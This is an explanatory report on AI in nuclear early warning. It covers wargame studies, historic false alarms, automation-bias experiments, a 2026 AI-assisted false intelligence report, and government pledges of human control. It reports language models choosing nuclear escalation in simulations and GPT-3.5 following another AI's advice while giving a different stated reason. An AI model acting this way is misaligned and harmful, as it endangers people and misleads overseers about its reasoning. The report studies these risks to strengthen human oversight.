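| Payne | Led one of two rival nuclear powers | 3 models, 21 games | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Touchent | Chose the last move against a defenceless opponent | 9 models, 30 runs per condition | 0 to 100% of runs, depending on the model, situation and language |
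| Jensen and colleagues | Answered multiple-choice questions about real countries | 8 models, about 380,000 answers | Under 2% of escalation answers |

### What the simulations can show about real advice

The three most recent of these experiments all included GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games, launched in 93 to 100 per cent of Touchent's runs, and chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. The measures differ, since a game has many turns and a multiple-choice question has one answer. But the gap is so large that none of these numbers can be used to estimate how often the model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

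Comparisons within one experiment are more informative. A model whose answer changes when someone repeats the question or changes the language it reasons in has a weakness as an adviser, however artificial the scenario. The experiments can also show that a kind of failure is possible. GPT-5.2's change under a deadline matters for nuclear warning because people assessing a real alarm also face a deadline.

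The four experiments do not show whether the models are more dangerous than human advisers, because none of them gave people the same test. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but that exercise had no nuclear options. The models' choices also do not predict what governments would do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly avoids claiming that its models behave like human leaders or states.

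Real staff work is also more structured than many simulations. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that professional crisis exercises assign roles, limit the possible actions and follow a set cycle of decisions. A military would give its model particular instructions, documents and tools, and officers could question its answers. Jensen and colleagues therefore want independent tests of each complete system intended for use, since it may behave differently from the basic model.

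The experiments are also limited because they asked models to choose an action, but not to judge whether a warning of attack was real, which is the most important question for attack assessment. A more relevant test would give a model sensor reports and intelligence, some from simulated attacks and some from false alarms, and ask how likely an attack was. Researchers could then measure how often the model missed an attack, how often it mistook a false alarm for an attack, and whether it gave the same answer when a case was repeated.

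## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Software that misjudges an attack does little harm if someone notices the mistake in time. An officer who approves each alert must reject the false ones, and one who only supervises the system must stop them before they go out. Both forms of control depend on people doubting a machine that is usually right. The evidence on whether they do comes from five well-known false alarms, a few experiments and some more recent military errors.

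### Five false alarms

| Alarm | Fault | What the computers showed | Who doubted it, and why | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thule radar, Greenland, 5 October 1960 | The radar detected the Moon | A massive Soviet attack, 99.9 per cent certain | NORAD officers or the radar's own staff (accounts differ) | Unclear |
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | Training data ran on a live computer | A large Soviet attack | Warning staff, because other sensors saw nothing and tensions were low | About six minutes |
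| NORAD and Strategic Air Command, 3 June 1980 | A computer chip failed | 2 missiles, then 0, then 200 | Operators, because the numbers made no sense | Unclear |
| Soviet satellite centre, 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflected off clouds | Five American missiles | Stanislav Petrov, because there were so few missiles, the system was new and the radars saw nothing | Unclear, with the missiles apparently 20 minutes away |
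| Russian warning radar, 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket took off | A rocket resembling a submarine-launched missile | Russian officers, because its path led away from Russia | Several minutes |

The Thule radar was new when the Moon rose over Norway into its beam. A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, compared with 0.02 seconds for a missile 3,000 kilometres away. The radar kept sending pulses, so the computer probably matched the Moon's late echoes to more recent pulses and calculated that they came from a much closer object. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, but the calculation behind that figure had not allowed for the Moon.

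In the popular version of the story, told in Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander, asked where Nikita Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that Moscow wouldn't launch a massive strike on its own leader. The political scientist Nathan Orlando credits the radar station instead. According to a summary of his account by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI, the station explained the echoes before NORAD had told the president. There is little doubt that the alarm happened, because it is covered in a formerly Top Secret 1975 history by the Institute for Defense Analyses, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning*. The evidence for the Khrushchev story is weaker. In either version, the officers had some time to think. According to the Air Defense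 Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, planners expected the new radars to give at least 15 minutes' warning before impact.

The alarm of November 1979 spread much further. A technician put a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack into a NORAD computer, and the system sent the simulation across the American nuclear command network, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Commanders stood the forces down after about six minutes. One account by the organization attributes the stand-down to satellites that failed to confirm the attack, while its earlier account credits the radar sites. In both accounts, people compared the warning with sensors that the training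 tape hadn't affected.

Six minutes after the first detection is minute 7 on Blair's timeline, when officers are still connecting the president's advisers. In 1979 the alarm had apparently reached the White House by then. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) reproduces the passage. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned the warning was false. The archive dates the call that woke Brzezinski to November 1979, although the hour would also fit the alarm of June 1980.

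That alarm came from a failed chip and what the news agency UPI (2019) calls "faulty message design". The computers constantly tested their links by sending messages laid out like a real attack report, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of those zeros to other digits. According to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980*, operators saw 2 incoming missiles, then none, then 200, and realized from the jumps that something was wrong with the equipment. Bomber crews had nonetheless begun manning their aircraft.

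The fault came back three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo of 6 June, reports that the computers produced almost the same information as before. Some bomber crews again started their engines. This time, officers settled the matter without calling a missile threat conference, and the airborne command post didn't move. The officers probably recognised the failure more easily because they had just seen it.

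In 1995 a Russian radar detected a rocket climbing from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights, and Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who is said to have opened his nuclear briefcase, though it is still unclear how seriously Russian leaders took the warning. The sensors worked properly, and the mistake was in identifying the rocket.

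### What is disputed about Petrov

*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) gives the standard account, in which Petrov judged the warning false, did not report an attack, and received an official reprimand for breaking protocol.

Writers disagree about what Petrov told his superiors. Some say he kept quiet, but in later interviews he said he had called headquarters and reported a malfunction. If so, he passed on his judgement together with the alarm, as a warning officer should.

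The larger dispute is about what would have happened if Petrov had believed the warning. Orlando writes that his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch. Russia's mission to the United Nations denied this in 2006, saying that neither superpower would have considered using nuclear weapons based on data from a single system. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but Podvig's reconstruction of Soviet command supports the denial, because the General Staff normally waited for nuclear explosions before it sought a launch order. Petrov probably stopped a dangerous alarm from reaching nervous leaders, but it is much less certain that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

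Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 the KGB's main objective was to avoid missing an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that NATO would attack under cover of an exercise in the autumn of 1983. An officer who relied only on the international situation would have had good reason to believe the satellite warning that night.

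### What made doubt possible

In 1979 and 1983, people could check a second set of sensors that did not share the fault. In 1980, the display looked wrong. Petrov also expected an American first strike to involve more than five missiles. People could notice these problems because they saw the separate parts of the warning, which a single combined score could have hidden.

A learned model might also make more convincing errors than a broken chip, whose numbers jump about because nothing in it models how missiles fly. A model trained on thousands of real launches could turn bad data into a smooth track with a plausible speed and launch site, and an operator would see nothing odd about it.

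Petrov's distrust of a new system also helped, but such distrust fades with use, even if the system can still fail in ways nobody has seen.

Low tension helped in 1979, but nobody can count on it in a crisis.

An officer who has dismissed many false alarms may also be slower to accept a real one. After the 1979 incident, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him.

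### Why five successes prove little

People caught all five of these alarms before anyone launched a weapon, but five successes are too few to rule out a high failure rate. If people missed 45 per cent of serious false alarms, they would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching five in a row (0.55⁵).

The five cases are also a biased sample, because they include only false alarms that were serious enough to frighten people but did not lead to war. If one had led to a nuclear war, few people would be left to study it. Warning staff also dismiss many false tracks so early that historians never hear of them.

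Not everybody caught the mistake. In 1979 and 1980, bomber crews, who had only their orders, acted on the warnings while others were checking them. This was a sensible precaution, since aircraft can return to base, but a rival might have seen the preparations. The people who stopped the alarms had access to other evidence.

People caused some of these errors too. A technician loaded the training tape in 1979, and someone failed to pass on Norway's notice in 1995. Better software might have prevented either mistake. The cases therefore show only that people with independent evidence can sometimes correct machines, not that people are more reliable.

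### An experiment modelled on Petrov

An undergraduate thesis tested how often people would choose differently with an AI adviser, which historical cases can't show. It put 113 people in a position similar to Petrov's and had each of them judge five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to look at 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first.

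Of the three groups of participants, one had only the indicators. The other two also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, though the experimenter had written it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. Of the two groups with assessments, one received good assessments for all four crises, while the other received one with a glaring mistake, which rated a low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

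In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Share that launched a nuclear strike | Number of people this implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had always been right | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

Four good predictions more than tripled the share of people who started a nuclear war, but one earlier failure removed the effect. The numbers are small, however. If four fewer people in the middle group had launched, that group's launch rate would have been 20 per cent and the difference might well have been due to chance.

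Following an adviser with a perfect record can be reasonable. If the AI had used secret data, deferring to it could have been the best choice. But the participants were told that it used only the 25 indicators in front of them, so its high estimate gave them no new facts. In a real warning centre, the software would usually draw on far more data than an officer could read, so the officer couldn't easily tell a mistake from a real insight.

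The experiment also had no group with a human adviser. People might have followed a confident human just as readily, which would mean the problem is deference to advice in general. Most participants (68 per cent) reported no relevant expertise, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Trained officers might take more care, and leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But real officers would also be under far greater stress, and their trust in the software might rest on years of good results rather than on four good results.

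Two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, showed a similar pattern in the same test. Without AI advice, neither launched in any of its ten runs of the final crisis. With advice from the previously reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its stated reason was that the indicators themselves looked dangerous, with no mention of the advice. Both models are now obsolete, but the result suggests caution about using one AI to check another. A second AI that can see the first one's answer may repeat that answer and give a different reason for it.

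### Trusting too much and too little

A much larger experiment suggests that trust depends on how much people know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most.

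This fits the suggestion in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience. But people can use a tool every day without learning how it fails, especially if it rarely fails visibly.

The participants in both experiments were mostly members of the public, and they faced only one kind of mistake, in which a machine gives bad advice and a person has to reject it. Automation bias can also lead people to overlook a problem the machine didn't flag, such as a real missile that the software discarded as a false track. This form of the bias is harder to study because the person never makes a visible decision.

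Too little trust in the machine can be just as dangerous as too much. Suppose an exercise contains 90 false alarms and 10 correct warnings. An officer who rejects every warning is right 90 per cent of the time but misses every attack. The Petrov-like experiment could not detect this problem because its final crisis tested only a wrong warning. The group that had seen the AI fail might also have ignored a correct one. A test of warning officers would have to count both the false alarms they accept and the attacks they miss.

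### Approving a shot in one minute

Operators of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, approved one of its mistakes in combat during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew believed it was heading for them. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

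Messmer notes that human operators were in the loop. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their trust therefore came from training as well as any lapse of attention. The army had good reason to teach it, because hesitation could be fatal if the missile was real.

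The Patriot crews' approval role would meet the usual definition of a human in the loop, but the crews had no quick, dependable way to find out that the computer was wrong. The Tornado's electronic identification, which should have marked it as friendly and given them a second source of evidence, had not worked.

People may also approve a machine's mistakes even when they know it is often wrong. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that picked out suspected members of Hamas in Gaza. The outlet reported that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp", despite evidence that up to 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong. The Israeli military has disputed this account. If it is accurate, telling officers the error rate isn't enough to make them catch mistakes, at least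 when their commanders want fast decisions and other people suffer the consequences.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. On 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false and that an analyst had written it with the help of AI.

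The account rests on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command that supplied the original intelligence answered CNN's questions. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes it in detail. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

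Shortly before the operation, officials took a closer look at the report and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. By then, military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. The reason they looked again isn't public, nor is the evidence that showed them the error. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

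The AI drew a wrong conclusion from a document and made that conclusion look official. It did not invent a ship or order an attack. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) emphasises that all of this happened under direct human supervision. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about how China would have responded, and the United States might have boarded the ship, found nothing and apologised.

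Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, a Japanese commentary, argues that the human in the loop worked, because commanders kept the final decision and officials checked the intelligence before acting. That is true of the last step, but the analyst and everyone who passed the report on while the aircraft took off were also in the loop, and they approved the false conclusion. A system that depends on its final check has little protection if that check fails, and a nuclear warning would allow far less time for that check than a slow-moving ship.

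Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. Going by the public facts, this is a fair description of the analyst. It fits the later readers less well, because they apparently didn't know that AI had produced the conclusion. They trusted a familiar kind of document from a colleague.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that there had always been bad officers who never asked where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources. According to Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, one source told CNN that the ship was not an isolated case of AI producing false intelligence. Several sources said that AI puts analysts under pressure to work faster, and that younger analysts, who are more used to the tools, may trust them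 without enough checking, which suggests that familiarity alone does not cure automation bias.

### When AI supplies the beliefs

Shanahan, the former Pentagon AI chief, thinks advanced models add a danger beyond automation bias. In his September 2026 remarks, he called this danger "epistemic capture" and described it as "more insidious". He argued more broadly that the greatest risk may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", without ever having authority over a weapon.

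Automation bias occurs when an officer gives too little weight to evidence against a particular output from a machine. For example, a screen shows "missile", the radar shows nothing, and the officer believes the screen. Epistemic capture, on the most natural reading of Shanahan's argument, happens earlier and more gradually. AI has already selected, translated and summarised the information the officer would use to question the output, so the officer may see no conflict.

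Suppose an officer receives three reports that a rival is preparing for war. One summarises radio intercepts, another describes activity at a missile base, and the third forecasts the rival's next move. The officer reads them carefully and finds that they agree. But the same AI wrote all three, and a mistranslated message led it to interpret ordinary activity at the base as preparation for war. The reports agree because they repeat the same mistake, so the officer can miss it without ignoring any evidence.

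This matters for missile warning even if no AI reads the sensors. As the rare-event calculation showed, an officer who believes war is near will take a single satellite alarm much more seriously, and here the officer would be reasoning correctly from a false belief.

Remedies for automation bias may not help when AI has shaped a general belief about a rival. An officer who distrusts the machine can look at the raw radar data, but nobody can check such a belief in a few minutes. It would be better to keep some channels of information free of AI, so that a person could still find evidence that contradicts it. Intelligence reports could also record the sources and software used to reach each conclusion. Either measure would have to be in place long before a crisis.

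The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. The chatbot's answer about the Chinese ship was at first a single output that an analyst believed too easily. Once it was in a standard report, it became part of what other people took to be true. No experiment has yet measured epistemic capture separately, so its size is unknown. Newspapers, advisers and secret services have always shaped what leaders believe, but one model might influence many of these sources at once, which could be new.

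### Remedies for over-trust

Letting people see the machine fail is the remedy with the most direct experimental support. In the Petrov-like experiment, one bad prediction during training brought the launch rate back to that of people with no AI. The officers who contained the second alarm of June 1980 may have benefited from a similar experience. Simulated failures are easy to stage, and a warning officer might otherwise never see a serious failure during a posting.

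Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The participants faced the final test shortly after the failure, while a warning officer might need the lesson two years later. People who see only one kind of failure may also learn to recognise only that kind. Exercises would need to include missed attacks, false alarms, and cases in which the software looks wrong but is right. Otherwise, officers might simply learn to reject its warnings. The Patriot crews show that training can also teach people to trust software too much. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, a defence journal article, also recommends focused training against over-reliance and greater transparency, but it doesn't establish which kind of training works.

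There is weaker evidence that showing the AI's uncertainty helps. It should help if the numbers are well calibrated, since an officer ought to treat 60 per cent differently from 99 per cent. But in the experiment, almost a third of the group that trusted the AI still launched when it gave a 67 per cent chance of attack, which meant a one-in-three chance that no attack was coming. The AI's recommendation to strike may have mattered more than the number. The number given at Thule was precise but worthless. A short reason for doubt, such as "no radar contact" or "unlike any recorded launch", would probably be more useful than a number, because the officer could check it.

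People used raw data to catch the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and a good check requires keeping that data visible. But the experiment suggests that this isn't enough. All the participants could see the 25 indicators, and many of them followed the AI anyway. They had 105 seconds, or about four seconds per indicator, to read, judge and decide. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with a "firehose of information" in a crisis. A screen showing every sensor reading could also overwhelm them. It would be better to show the few measurements that most clearly distinguish a real attack from a fault, starting with what each type of sensor reports by itself.

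Officers could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. An analyst who has written "probably sunlight" would then have to explain a change of mind, and supervisors could later compare the two judgements. Given how automation bias works, this could help, but it takes time, and the experiments described here did not test it.

A separate checking team comes closest to what has worked in practice. Warning staff in 1979 checked with people at other sensors, and officials who reviewed the report on the Chinese ship found its error. If the checkers receive the AI's score with the data, they may accept it for the same reasons as the first team. The results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest that a software checker could do so too. To be independent, the checkers need the original data and either different software or none, and they should not learn the first verdict until they have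 reached their own.

Such a team needn't add delay if it works at the same time as the first. In Blair's timeline, both teams could start when the satellite detects a plume at minute 1 and report at minute 4. If they agreed, the report would go forward as usual. If they disagreed, leaders would learn of the disagreement along with the alarm, instead of receiving one confident rating. This would require a second group of trained staff on every shift, most of whom would never see a real attack.

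Checking needs a common standard as well. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, after the ship incident, officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety rules, with no single standard for verifying the results. One source familiar with military policy said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. A simple rule would bar anyone from acting on an AI-assisted report until a second person has traced its main claim to the original source, which in the ship's case was the manifest.

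Some checks may move into the software. Keating reports that after an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, Palantir changed its Maven targeting system to re-examine the intelligence behind its recommendations. Outdated data was the likely cause of the strike, though Maven's exact role is still in question. An automatic check could catch an old date that a tired analyst would miss, but it can't replace an independent check, because a system that misreads a source may misread it again.

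## Can a promise of human control be defined and checked?

Visible raw data, separate checking teams and planted errors help only if a military adopts and keeps using them. Governments' public promises are more general, usually that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons. To judge such a promise, an outsider needs to know which step it covers, whom it binds, and how anyone would be able to tell if a government broke it.

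### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers the order and the launch, and "informing" covers early warning, because a missile warning is the main thing that would inform the decision. Britain, France and the United States used almost the same wording that year in a joint paper for members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But they promised "human control and involvement", which is looser than a human in the loop.

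The word "critical" leaves the promise open to different readings. Suppose software discards 960 of the 1,200 false tracks that accompany each real launch, and no analyst looks at the discarded tracks. One official could say that sorting tracks is routine and that only the report that reaches the president is critical. Another could say that the sorting is as critical as any other step, because the software might discard a real missile.

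Strategic Command repeated the American promise of human control in March 2025. A year later, its new commander said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help interpret "vast data streams", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The statement describes a use of AI but sets no limit on it. A later commander can quietly drop a promise made in annual testimony by leaving it out, and a president can replace a posture review.

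Congress put a narrower version into law in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The three safeguards listed are the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from those who give orders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. None of them concerns whether an attack is real. Congress passes a defence act every year, so it could quickly extend the policy to warning or drop it.

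In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is a political one that covers only the final decision, and Biden has since left office. Britain has promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons however it uses AI, which also concerns the decision. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that an Indian member of parliament told a UN meeting in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

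Under Russia's published doctrine, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons, but that isn't a promise about AI. Russia's Perimeter system exists to carry out a launch when the president can't give the order. Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly make a public promise about their control.

| Promise | Steps it covers | How firmly it binds | What it leaves open |
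| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing and executing the president's decision | Policy that a later president can replace | Which actions are "critical" |
| British, French and US joint paper, 2022 | Informing and executing each state's decision | Political statement | Which actions are "critical", and how much involvement is enough |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | What counts as control, and everything before the decision |
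| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Weapons, the checking of orders, and carrying out the decision | US policy set by law | Detection and attack assessment |
| Strategic Command, 2025 | Informing and executing the president's decision | A commander's testimony | Whether later commanders keep to it |
| India, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement at the UN | Everything before the decision |

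The promises by China and India, and the one Britain made on its own, apply only to the decision. The wording that also covers the warning comes from three allies, and it depends on an undefined word. A government could therefore let software filter tracks, assign confidence levels to its results and alert leaders, all without human approval, and still keep most of the promises in the table.

Su and colleagues similarly conclude that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions need it. They add that countries define NC3 differently. The American definition includes the systems leaders use to follow what is happening, whereas in China the term refers mainly to software for the technical side of command and control. If both governments promised to keep humans in control of NC3, an American official would probably take the promise to cover warning satellites, but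 a Chinese official might not.

### What the United Nations asked for

The broadest demand came from countries without nuclear weapons. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. Mexico proposed it, and the first sponsors included Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Its opening demand is that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints this demand in its *NPT Briefing Book 2026*.

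The General Assembly resolution covers the whole system, which includes early warning under the American definition. It doesn't specify how much human control is enough, or whether a supervisor with a cancel button would meet the requirement. "Demands" is strong language for the Assembly, but such resolutions don't bind the countries that vote on them.

The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine against were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of those have nuclear weapons. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, notes that all the nuclear-armed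 states opposed the resolution or abstained, which would put China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers.

The votes against the resolution do not show support for automated launch. Three of the opponents had promised human control in 2022, in words that also cover informing the decision. The resolution goes further than their promise because it has no limiting word like "critical" and it ties human control to nuclear disarmament. Those are plausible reasons to oppose it, and Russia also dislikes outside standards for human control. But a government that wanted to keep the option of automating early warning would have voted the same way.

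The same committee approved a more general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) describes them in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* as the first such talks under UN auspices. China's disarmament ambassador said there that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control.

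Treaty conferences have added little that binds a nuclear-armed state. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, so its members did not agree on a common position on AI. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended a review later that year of the separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. There, 75 states urged the nuclear powers to keep their weapons entirely under human control and warned against AI in nuclear command, according to ETV Bharat (2026).

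It is unclear whether the General Assembly's 2026 session will produce a successor to resolution 80/23. RSIS credits that resolution with giving countries a place to keep discussing the subject. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more skeptical, citing rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between countries with nuclear weapons and those without.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

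China and the United States made faster progress with each other, though not specifically on nuclear warning. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Xi visited the White House a few days later, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

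War on the Rocks (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of that meeting. The Chinese account included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control", which is broader than the 2024 statement but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The American account included a promise of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI), with the next exchange due by November. Neither account included any means of enforcement or verification.

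Whether the deadline was met depends on what counts as an exchange. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik. He expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi said the two sides should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders therefore discussed the subject by the deadline, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue.

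The next day, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. A meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin on the same trip produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks.

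The word "involved" is weak because it describes both a supervisor on the loop and an officer who approves an alert without understanding it. The American operation against the Chinese ship earlier in 2026 would have met Bessent's rule, since an analyst sent out the AI-generated report, other people passed it on, and people ordered the aircraft into the air. The rule is also limited to launching an operation, so it doesn't cover issuing a missile alert.

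### Setting a limit on the risk

Saltini and Pan argue that promises of human control can create a false sense of security, because they specify how a system must work without limiting how often it may fail. They would rather have governments agree on a maximum acceptable chance of an accidental launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 a year.

The idea comes from nuclear power regulation. American regulators used to require particular safety features, such as several backup systems, without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led regulators to use the method more widely. By 1986 they had a benchmark that a reactor should have less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of releasing a large amount of radioactive material. The operator could choose how to meet it.

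The regulator explains this approach with the example of a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or an automatic device opens it. On this view, requiring a human in the loop is like requiring the skydiver to pull a cord, because both rules specify the method rather than the result.

Analysts calculate the risk with an event tree. They start with a fault and estimate the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. In Saltini and Pan's example, described earlier, software generates false threat data, and either the backup systems or the operators might catch it. The version below adds a last branch for the leaders' decision and uses invented numbers for two designs.

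| Branch | Officers check the original data | Officers see only the software's summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software invents an attack | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| Backup systems miss it | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 100 |
| Officers miss it | 1 time in 20 | 1 time in 2 |
| Leaders order a launch because of it | 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | 1 in 20 million a year | 1 in 2 million a year |

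Both designs have a human in the loop, but only the first meets the limit. This distinction is the best argument for the method. Unlike a simple promise of human approval, the method gives the military a reason to care what the officers can see.

However, the limit applies to all faults combined. If ten faults each carried a risk of 1 in 20 million, the total would be about 1 in 2 million, and the first design would fail too. Each later probability in the tree must also be estimated for cases where the earlier safeguards have already failed. A broken computer that defeats the backup system may also corrupt the data the officers check, so multiplying separately measured failure rates can make the system look much safer than it is.

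The last branch is the hardest to estimate because nobody knows how often leaders would launch in response to a convincing false warning. If they would do so 1 time in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, the first design's risk rises to 1 in 2 million a year, five times the limit. Reactor operators can count how often pumps and valves break across many reactors. Engineers can do the same for chips and data links in a warning system, but they can't count how often presidents would launch on a false warning.

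No one could confirm the total by waiting, either. By the statistical rule used earlier for testing software, it would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 1 in 10 million a year.

Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, and would also keep layers of backup. They accept that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify, or too high at any achievable level. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show that human control alone is inadequate. Their case is persuasive for comparing designs but less so for setting an international limit, because a government that wanted to install a system could choose the numbers that made it pass.

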